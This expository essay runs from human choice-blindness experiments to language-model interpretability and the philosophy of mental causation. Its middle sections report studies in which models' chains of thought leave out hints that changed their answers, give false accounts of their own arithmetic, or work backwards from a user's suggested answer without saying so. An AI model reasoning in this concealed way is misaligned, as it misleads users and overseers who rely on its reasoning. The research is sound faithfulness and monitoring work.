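The stockings study can't show that any particular person was mistaken, since some people would have chosen the right-hand pair in any position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) designed an experiment that could, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation of the choice. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

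The researchers dropped two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 46 (13%) of these at the time. The researchers then questioned them in stages, finally telling them about the swaps and letting them pick out any photographs they suspected. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting every form of detection, including doubtful ones. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to catch than swaps between similar ones. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

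People defended the swapped photographs much as they defended the ones they had chosen. Independent raters who didn't know which explanations were which found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some explanations of the swapped photographs can't have been true. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he made his choice because of the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Other explanations seemed to preserve something of the original choice, as when a participant said that a woman with a solemn face had smiled. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness", and suggested that a radical reading of their results would also cast doubt on the explanations people gave when no photograph was swapped.

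The swapped-photograph study shows that people can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with their choice, so the fact that a reason is convincing is only weak evidence that it caused the choice. The study doesn't show that people also invented their reasons for the unswapped choices, and most of those reasons could still be real.

Other researchers have repeated the effect, with widely varying detection rates. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that it has appeared in various domains. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, experimenters altered people's ratings instead of swapping photographs, and participants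 detected about 40% of the changes.

The detection rate also depends on how the experimenter asks. In an experiment with 87 adolescents, reported in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about one in ten detected the manipulation at the time, but more than half did when questioned afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that many people who seem blind to a swap have in fact detected it. They may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or an argument, and knowingly make up reasons for a choice they didn't make.

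Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the procedure but gave participants expert help in describing some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The team agreed that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but concluded that they can become aware of it through specific mental acts. The improvement is impressive, although detecting a swap requires only remembering which face one chose. A shopper could remember perfectly that she picked the right-hand stockings and still not know that their position caused her choice.

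### When a thought feels like a cause

In all these studies, people gave their reasons after the choice. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley instead examined the feeling, during an action, that one's own thought is causing it. They took up Hume's view of the will and proposed that people infer that a thought caused an act much as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. Three conditions encourage the inference.

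- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the act. If a struck ball waits a while before it rolls, it seems to have started by itself.
- Consistency: the thought fits the act, as the second ball normally moves off in the direction of the first.
- Exclusivity: there is no other visible cause, such as a third ball that arrives at the moment of impact.

Wegner and Wheatley asked readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this happened again, you would probably start to feel that you were moving the branch. They held that we come to feel we move our own arms and legs in the same way.

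Priority corresponds roughly to the contact model's requirement of a prior event, and consistency to its requirement of intelligibility. Nothing in the list corresponds to an unbroken connection or to transfer, presumably because nobody can see the causal chain from her thought to her arm. Exclusivity partly makes up for this by ruling out rival causes, but only visible ones.

To test the first condition, the researchers needed people to have a thought that matched someone else's action. Each of 51 students sat opposite a person who seemed to be another participant but worked for the researchers. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty toys. They stopped about every half minute, and the student marked a line to show how far the stop was her own doing, from 0 for "I allowed the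 stop to happen" to 100 for "I intended to make the stop".

The student heard music through headphones, which was her cue to stop the cursor, and occasional words, which she took to be a distraction. On four trials the accomplice, following recorded instructions, forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

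On average, the students rated these forced stops 52 out of 100 for intention. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. The researchers also checked whether hearing a word drew the students towards the toy it named, which would have made them partly responsible for the stops. When the accomplice let the students stop where they liked, they stopped no closer to the toys they had heard named than to others.

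The evidence is weaker than the design. Forcing a stop was often difficult, so each of the four timings had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 of the 51 students, and only eight students had them for all four. A mark of 52 is also close to the middle of the line. Even when the accomplice left the stop to the students, their marks averaged just 56, so they seem to have been unsure how much of the action was theirs. Two people were holding the board, and some students may have felt that they were doing something together.

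Later experiments, though not exact replications, point the same way. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues had people perform a voodoo hex on someone. Those whom the researchers had led to think ill of the victim were more likely to believe they had done harm. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* describes experiments in which people felt some control over another person's arm movements after cues that matched the movements. But it argues that this kind of inference can't easily explain cases where errors in predicting one's own movements play a large part. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* compares Wegner's theory with a rival, which holds that the feeling of control comes mainly from the motor system, which predicts the results of each movement.

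If the feeling of willing an act is an inference, as Wegner and Wheatley argue, then it can be mistaken. They grant that real and apparent causes probably match some of the time, but their experiment doesn't support their claim that it is an error to believe our conscious thoughts cause our actions. The experiment produced the feeling in a situation arranged so that the thought could not have been the cause. That is little evidence about the far more common situation in which a woman thinks of her coffee and reaches for it with nobody else holding her arm. To find out whether the thought matters there, someone would have to change it and see what she does.

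### Planting a hint in a question

That kind of test is much easier with a language model. A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical operations that engineers adjust, using huge amounts of text, until it becomes good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To write, it predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. Models often do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and companies now train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The model takes in these steps before it produces the answer, so the chain of thought is a prior event with an unbroken connection to the answer. A shopper's explanation has neither property, because it comes after her choice. But the model's answer might still have been the same without the chain of thought.

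The hint test has four steps.

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

This resembles the "ocean-moon" study but allows a much better comparison. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare students who had learned a cue with other students who hadn't. Researchers can give both versions of a question to the same model, which keeps no memory of the first when it receives the second.

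Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The team read 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue had favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

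The explanations changed to fit the answer. One question was whether it is plausible that the soccer player Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the cue, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered that the sentence was plausible. When the answer to every example was "A", which stood for "implausible" in this question, the model wrote that the phrase isn't common in soccer and probably belongs to another sport. Anyone who read only the second explanation would think the model knew too little about soccer.

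In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the technical data that came with the question. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they omitted the hint than when they mentioned it, so saving space doesn't explain the omissions.

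A model may also change its answer by chance, so some of the selected cases have nothing to do with the hint. The researchers corrected for this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model first answers A on 100 questions with four options each, and is then given a hint that points to C. It changes its answer to C in 30 cases and to B or D in 10. If random changes are equally likely to go to each of the other options, about 5 of the changes to C are random and the hint caused the other 25. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 cases, the model acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 out of 25 cases, or 40%, not 10 out of 30.

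The same team also trained models in six artificial settings that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, which made it the main cause of their answers, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

As with the stockings, one could reply that the researchers chose cases in which omission was likely. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. Later in 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used hints that were hard to decipher. When a model couldn't use a hint without working through it in writing, the chain of thought revealed the hint in all but 3 of more than 21,000 cases. Anthropic's low figures therefore show that a chain of thought can leave out a simple cause, but not how often models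 leave out the causes of complicated decisions. Both models Anthropic tested have also since had several successors, which may behave differently.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a similar middle position in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They accept chains of thought as a sound basis for judging whether current models are being deceptive, but warn that chains of thought may not be enough for later models.

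### How a model added 36 and 59

A hint test changes a model's input and checks its output, without examining the computation in between. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made up of "features" that each respond to a recognisable kind of input, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how these features influenced one another as the model produced an answer. Then they suppressed or strengthened some of the features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the trace.

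They traced how the model added 36 and 59, and found two paths working at once. One path estimated the size of the sum, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get somewhere around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method works, but it isn't the one the researchers found the model using. They suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without a description of a method suited to a neural network.

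The students who said the messy crib had moved them may similarly have drawn on a general idea of what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that the reported cause had no effect, while the Anthropic team could partly describe the process that produced the model's answer. Their method leaves out some of what the network does, and they reported that it gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition is among the clearer cases because they checked the trace by intervening in the network.

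The model gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer. If the model had first written out the same steps, including carrying the 1, and then read off the answer, the same words might have been a true account. So whether a stated method is the real one can depend on when the model writes it as well as on its content.

### Idle reasoning and incomplete reasoning

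A chain of thought that fails to mention a hint might mislead in two ways. It might play no part in causing the answer, like the remark about dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde. Or it might help cause the answer but omit something else that also did. The shopper who judged the last pair of stockings smoothest may be a human example of the second, if the position of the stockings led to her judgment and her judgment led to her choice. The hint test alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

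To find out whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, researchers have to change the reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. On some sets of questions the model nearly always gave the same answer, while on a set of algebra problems the answer changed more often than not. The effect of the reasoning therefore depends on the task, and a model that can answer an easy question at once may still write several paragraphs that don't affect its answer.

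But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect. Like Suzy's stone, they may have produced the result this time, even if the model could have reached it without them.

In a more recent test, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*) had a model choose moves in a small maze. They replaced part of its reasoning about one decision with reasoning from another, then made it choose at that point. Its move followed the transplanted reasoning. So the text can control what the model does, even though they also found that its preference for a move often settles well before that move appears in the text. This doesn't prove that the model normally needs its own reasoning. A driver may take a wrong turn because someone has moved a road sign, even on a route she could have driven correctly without signs.

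The clearest example of incomplete reasoning comes from the same Anthropic work as the addition example. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine on its own. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, so the answer was 4. The trace showed that the model had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer to find the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

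Here the written steps seem to have helped produce the answer. The model had already written 0.8 when it multiplied it by 5, and the multiplication is correct. Each step follows from the one before. But the reasoning began with the user's 4, which it doesn't mention, and a reader who checked every line would have no reason to suspect this unless she knew the cosine.

A further test could show how much of a hint's influence passes through the model's written reasoning. A researcher could let the model reason with the hint present, then delete the hint, keep the reasoning, and ask for the answer again. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the written reasoning is enough to carry the hint's influence. If it returns to its original answer, the hint was acting by a route that bypassed the text, and researchers would have to look for that route in the network itself.

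## A language model in a grid world: finding which internal states cause its moves

In one way it is easier to look for causes inside a language model than inside a brain. A researcher can read every number a model computes on the way to its next word, change any of them, and rerun the model from exactly the same starting point, whereas nobody can record every neuron in a monkey as it reaches for fruit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out that this almost reverses the usual difficulties of causal research, because researchers know a network's causal structure completely, down to each parameter, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

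### A complete chain of proximate causes

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. The list goes through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a block of units called neurons does further calculations, and the layer adds the results to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a score for every token it could write next. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations at that layer.

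When a model playing a maze game writes "RIGHT", a full chain of proximate causes leads to that output. The score for "RIGHT" came from the last layer's activations, those came from the layer before, and so on back to the prompt. Each step takes its inputs only from earlier steps, which meets the contact model's requirements of a prior event and an unbroken connection. The steps are also intelligible in a thin sense, because anyone who knows the inputs and the rule can calculate the only number that could follow.

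But someone who asks why the model moved right wants to know, for example, whether it had located the key or had lost track of where it was. The causal chain doesn't explain the move in this way. The model in the study described below, gpt-oss-20b, has 2,880 activations for each token at each layer, and it typically writes about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before one move in a small maze. The chain behind a single move therefore includes over four million numbers per layer.

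### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small models that they train to read a fact from the activations of a larger one. They run the larger model on many mazes, record its activations and the player's true position, and train the probe to predict the position from the activations. Then they test the probe on positions that were not in its training data. For each possible answer, the simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total.

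A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A passer-by can tell from a car's warm bonnet that someone has driven it recently, but the warmth doesn't move the car.

To find out whether a state matters, researchers have to change it. In patching, they copy some activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, let the second run continue, and see whether its output changes to match the first. In steering, they add a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. All three are interventions in Woodward's sense.

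### A key, a door and 3,194 moves

Okcu and colleagues used both methods on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They drew a nine-by-nine maze in text characters. To reach the goal, the model had to pick up a key and then go through a locked door. At each step it saw the whole maze and whether it had the key, wrote out its reasoning, and chose one of four directions. It had no record of its earlier moves, so whatever caused a move had to be in the current prompt, in the reasoning that followed, or in the model's fixed parameters. The researchers collected 200 trajectories, or attempts at the maze, containing 3,194 decisions.

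An earlier study with the same model shows why behaviour alone wasn't enough. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the model solved every key-and-door maze they gave it. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. It may have wrongly treated the key as necessary, or it may have tended to go towards keys regardless. Smith and colleagues describe the same uncertainty about a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door.

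Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs and preferences separately. To estimate its beliefs, they trained probes to read the player's position, whether the player had the key, and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each possible state of the game. The researchers inferred the preferences from the model's moves, assigning values to states so that the moves tended to lead to states with higher values. Both estimates are defined by these procedures, and the researchers don't claim that the model has beliefs or preferences like a person's.

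They then measured how well each move fitted the two estimates. Let q(s) be the probability that the probes give to state s, and v(s, a) the inferred value of the state that move a leads to from s. The expected value of a move is

Q(a) = Σₛ q(s) v(s, a).

If the model makes move a, the belief-action gap is

R = max Q(a′) − Q(a),

where the maximum is over all four possible moves a′. In words, the gap is how much more the best move would have been worth than the actual one, given where the probes place the player and what the model seems to value. It is zero if the model makes the best move by that standard.

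The researchers illustrate this with an invented case in which the belief is spread over nine squares. Going right has an expected value of 2.47, and going up has one of 3.95. The model goes right, so the gap is 1.48. If it could have learned its exact position before choosing, it could have expected 5.34, which is 1.39 more than the value of going up. This difference is the value of knowing the state, and it measures the loss due to uncertainty rather than to a move that fits the belief badly.

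They made both measurements before and after reasoning. For the first, they made the model choose a move straight from the prompt.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded belief better, although the belief had become vaguer. In states not seen in training, the probes found the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, and came within one step of it 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. So the better fit doesn't seem to come from a more precise picture of the maze.

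Arghal and colleagues' results suggest why the picture of the layout fades as the model reasons. In their study too, the activations held less information about the maze's layout after reasoning and more about the next move. The model may no longer need the layout once it has chosen a move, just as a driver who has decided to turn left at the lights no longer needs to keep the map in mind. If so, the belief that the probes read at the end of the reasoning isn't necessarily the one that led to the move.

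There are also two reasons to be cautious about the fall in the gap. First, when the probes spread their probabilities over many squares, each move's expected value averages over many outcomes. This can make the four moves look more alike, so even a poor move appears to lose little. A vaguer belief may therefore reduce the gap even if the model acts on it no better. Second, the inferred values are rough. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would give 25%. Okcu and colleagues found that the gap also fell under several other settings of the value model, but this doesn't rule out either problem.

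### When the model settles on a move

In 95 of the trajectories, the researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. They defined its commitment point as the earliest of these points after which its preferred move never changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify where the model stated its move in the text, its preference had typically settled about 500 tokens earlier.

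Finding a commitment point does not show that the action started there. Any series of preferences that changes at all has a last change, even if every change is random, and nobody can tell which change was the last until the series is over. Looking back from the outcome can make a gradual process seem to have a definite beginning, as with the average that Libet's team recorded. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. The chance of a change by the next interruption fell gradually, from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last, and Okcu and colleagues describe the process as gradual.

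If beliefs trigger changes of preference, we might expect a belief to change when a preference does. For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions at each stage of its reasoning: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. It switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. However, none of the questions was about the route. People in a maze often change their minds because they have just worked out that a corridor leads nowhere, and these questions would not detect that kind of change in belief.

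In three further cases the model walked into a wall, yet when the researchers asked what was in that direction, it correctly answered that there was a wall. People do something similar when they drop a wrapper where the bin used to be, though they could tell you if asked that the bin has moved. The researchers present these cases as illustrations. They also asked the questions in separate runs, so the questions may have brought out information that played no part in the original move. At the least, being able to retrieve a fact isn't enough to make it guide an action.

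### Changing the words

The team transplanted reasoning from one decision into another for 396 mismatched pairs. The model then gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the transplanted reasoning had led to, and less than 17% to the move it had originally made in response to the prompt.

A single sentence claiming that a move is correct can change the model's choice. The researchers added a sentence to the model's own reasoning saying that its second-choice move was the correct one. If the model had been giving less than 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested one. When that probability was 95% or more, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence that named no move changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

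In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) tested whether the information that should decide an agent's action does decide it. Each task offered six responses, such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring. Jia changed the decisive information and checked whether the response changed to match, then changed something irrelevant and checked that the response stayed the same. In one test, an open model with 32 billion parameters gave the right response 99.8% of the time with the decisive information and 3.7% of the time without it. In another, two models were always right when they saw only the decisive information, and were right 3.3% of the time when they saw only the surrounding context.

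This resembles Bishop's proposal that an intentional movement must be sensitive to the content of the intention. The test can apply that proposal without an account of what happens between the information and the response. But in the test with two models, the decisive information included the code for the correct action, so responding to it was closer to following an instruction than to acting on a belief. When Jia put in decisive information from a different task, one of the models followed it anyway in 96% of cases. Jia also says that the method tests information in the prompt and doesn't identify a mechanism inside the model.

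### Changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the move by editing the model's activations. They edited those for the last twelve or so tokens of reasoning, because a probe could use them to predict fairly accurately how settled the model was on a move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than adding a random direction of the same size. Copying in a small part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations for those tokens at a single layer produced it in 20.8% of cases at the most effective layer.

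The contrast with the transplanted text is striking, but the comparison is uneven. A transplant can replace hundreds of tokens, and every layer processes the new words. The edits changed one layer for about a dozen tokens and left the earlier reasoning in place, where the attention heads could still use it. Also, the probe had measured how settled the model was, while the edits were meant to change which move it made. A state that reflects how sure someone is need not determine what she chooses. The researchers say that their results don't rule out that the model uses the information, and that they had no direction known to work in this model to check their method against.

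The same approach worked in a different kind of network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error. The player pushes four boxes around an eight-by-eight grid onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. For each square, the researchers trained linear probes to predict from the agent's internal activations whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so they weren't simply computing good moves from the board position.

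When the researchers drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes a route changed while the agent was computing, for instance because a wall blocked the first version. The researchers altered the activations that represented these plans, and report that they could make the agent form and carry out plans they chose. This is much better evidence that the plans cause the moves than the probes alone provide.

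The Sokoban agent may have been easier to steer than a language model, because its network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Anyone who wants to change the plan for a square therefore knows where to look. A language model that reads a maze as text has no such layout. But small internal changes can have large effects in language models too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether simple statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that strongly influenced the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they had for a matching statement with the opposite answer removed 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the correct answer. A true-or-false verdict is a much simpler output than a route through a maze, so the neurons behind it may also be easier to find.

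### When another part takes over

An edit can also have little effect because other parts of the network compensate for it. Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it most closely in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given the words "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model gives its highest score to "Mary". Three attention heads help raise that score. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other one, and that removing the three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28.

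When the three heads are removed, eight other heads start to raise the score for "Mary", so we can't conclude from that result alone that the three were responsible for about a ninth of the lead. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported these backup heads in 2022. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues then found the same pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where removing one layer's attention heads while the model was completing a factual sentence led later layers to restore about 70% of the lost score. They named this the Hydra effect, after the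 monster that grows new heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that several models also compensate for the removal of single heads, though usually incompletely.

This is a case of backup causation, like Billy's stone behind Suzy's. Simple dependence understates the three heads' causal role because other components would have done their job. McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should hold the original component responsible for the output, or the ones that compensate after its removal. In the intact model, the original component seems to be responsible, since the backups contribute little until it is removed.

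Defenders of dependence wanted to hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone hits nothing, but they needed a principle for choosing what to hold fixed. Researchers who study networks have one. They define a component's direct effect as the change in the output when they alter that component and keep every other one at its original value. The backups can't respond, so the three heads get full credit. But this principle leaves out any effect a component has through others. If we held everything else fixed in the story of the bottle, including the flight of Suzy's stone, her throw would have no effect on the bottle.

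Gong and colleagues hold only the backups fixed. To find them, they measure the effect of removing each head, first with the three original heads present and then with them gone. A backup matters much more when the original heads are gone, while an irrelevant head matters in neither case. When they ranked heads by the difference between the two measurements, a documented backup came above another head in 94% of comparisons, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. When they removed the three heads and kept the backups they had found at their original values, the lead for "Mary" fell sharply.

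### A backup or a counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. They point out that removing a component compares only two situations, with and without it, so the test can't distinguish a part that starts working when the component fails from one that was responding to the component all along. So they kept the one or two neurons that carried the true-or-false verdict and turned down their signal in steps. The signal's strength, λ, is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the neuron's value is halfway between its values for the true and the false version of a statement, and −1 when the neuron has the value for the opposite version.

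If a backup switched on, its contribution would stay level until the signal had weakened enough, and then rise. For most components the researchers found something close to a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is what the component contributes to the correct answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ shows how strongly the component responds to it. They drew each line from three strengths and used it to predict the contribution at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably. For 52 of those, γ was negative, so they opposed the signal, and the researchers call them counterweights.

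Under the formula, a counterweight can look just like a dormant backup. Suppose a component's "own" is 5 and its γ is −5. In an ordinary run it contributes 5 − 5 = 0, so someone who removed it would conclude that it was idle. When the signal is set to zero, it contributes 5, as if it had switched on as a backup, but it follows the same rule in both cases. In the bottle example, Billy eases off in proportion to how hard Suzy throws, and completely at her usual strength, rather than waiting to see whether she throws.

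The difference between a backup and a counterweight matters for deciding what contributed to the output in the ordinary run. A true backup plays no part in producing the output until something fails, but the counterweight responds to the signal even in the ordinary run. Its total contribution of zero is misleading because its two influences cancel out. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This seriously challenges the usual description of the "Mary" example, but the other three heads didn't fit, and nearly all of the other evidence comes from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer.

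On either view, a component can matter a good deal and still appear to have no effect when a researcher removes it or edits it alone. Okcu and colleagues let the rest of gpt-oss-20b respond to their edits, so the low success rate might mean that they changed the wrong state, or that other parts of the network restored the original move. They could tell which by repeating the edits while keeping the later layers from responding to anything else. If the move then changed, the edited state had been influencing it.

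## The singer and the glass: whether the meaning of a state, or the history behind it, can cause an action

Suppose that one of the edits to gpt-oss-20b had worked, so that changing the activations that represent the player's position changed the move. The next layer would have done the same arithmetic on those numbers even if they had represented the weather. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, illustrated this kind of worry with a soprano. She may shatter a glass with her high notes while singing a plea for mercy, but the glass would break in the same way if the sounds meant nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental causation adds the example of a square paperweight that falls into soft clay. Its shape explains the outline of the dent and its mass explains the depth, but its price explains neither.

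A belief that there is coffee in a cup may be like the soprano's plea. Some state of the woman's brain sends signals to her arm because of the state's electrical and chemical properties. If those properties fully explain the effect, the fact that the state is about coffee has no influence on her arm. Dretske refused to accept this. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him as writing that he failed to see why beliefs and desires would be worth having if they were not causally relevant to behaviour.

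### A coin that works by its shape

Dretske also compared beliefs to coins. When Gus puts a quarter into a vending machine, the machine responds to the coin's size, shape and weight. The coin is a quarter because a United States mint produced it, but a good counterfeit without this history works the machine just as well.

Many philosophers accept externalism, the view that the content of a mental state (what it is about) depends partly on its owner's surroundings and history, much as a coin's being a quarter depends on the coin's history. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this view in 1975. He imagined a planet whose lakes are filled with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Suppose that Lilian, who lives on Earth, has a double there whose brain is just like hers, apart from the water in it. When Lilian thinks about water, her double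 thinks about the other liquid, because that is what the double has always seen and drunk.

If externalism is true, there is a simple argument that content does no work.

1. What a brain state causes next depends only on its local properties, such as which neurons are firing and what they connect to.
2. The content of a brain state depends partly on things far away or long ago.
3. So two brain states can have different contents and all the same local properties, and in the same body they would cause the same movements.
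4. So the content makes no difference to the movements.

The first step comes from the contact model's requirement of connection. A distant lake or a past event can affect the arm only through something in the body now. The argument differs from the exclusion argument about intentions and neurons. Nobody could remove the monkey's intention without changing its neurons. But what a brain state is about could in principle be different in an identical brain, if its owner had a different past.

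### Something local to take its place

Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor replied in 1990 that whenever we explain behaviour by its content, some local property can stand in for that content. For Lilian it might be a pattern of neural activity, and for a computer it might be the form of a stored symbol. On Earth, the neural pattern occurs reliably when Lilian believes there is water in front of her and not otherwise. So if she hadn't believed this, she wouldn't have reached out her hand. Her reaching depends on the content of her belief, although that content consists partly of facts about lakes and taps.

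But the same is true of the coin. If Gus hadn't put in a quarter, he would have put in nothing, and the machine wouldn't have given him a drink. We still don't think that coming from the mint makes the coin work, because we can test its history separately from its shape and weight. A perfect counterfeit has the same shape and weight but not the history, and the drink still comes out. Lilian's double is the mental equivalent of a counterfeit, since she reaches for her glass in the same way. This makes Woodward's reply to the exclusion argument harder to use here, because that reply relied on nobody being able to have an intention without some realiser. A content can change while its stand-in stays the same, so holding the stand-in fixed seems to be a fair test, and content fails it. Some philosophers, including Stephen Stich, have concluded that a scientific psychology should do without content.

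Others have looked for a kind of content that is itself local, which they call narrow content. It is whatever Lilian's thought has in common with the thoughts of anyone whose brain is exactly like hers, even a brain in a vat wired to a supercomputer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doubts whether this is content at all. We could also say that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value", but this would only be a new name for their shape and weight, and a shopkeeper who knew which coin was counterfeit would still refuse it.

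We can also describe the effect more broadly. Lilian reaches for water and her double reaches for something else, so perhaps the content of Lilian's belief explains why her movement is a reach for water, while her neurons explain why her arm moves forward. This description is correct, but it already includes the fact about the cause whose influence is in question. Similarly, when the coin is genuine, the drink that comes out of the machine is "a drink bought with real money", but this doesn't show that the mint had any effect inside the machine.

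### Why this state moves this limb

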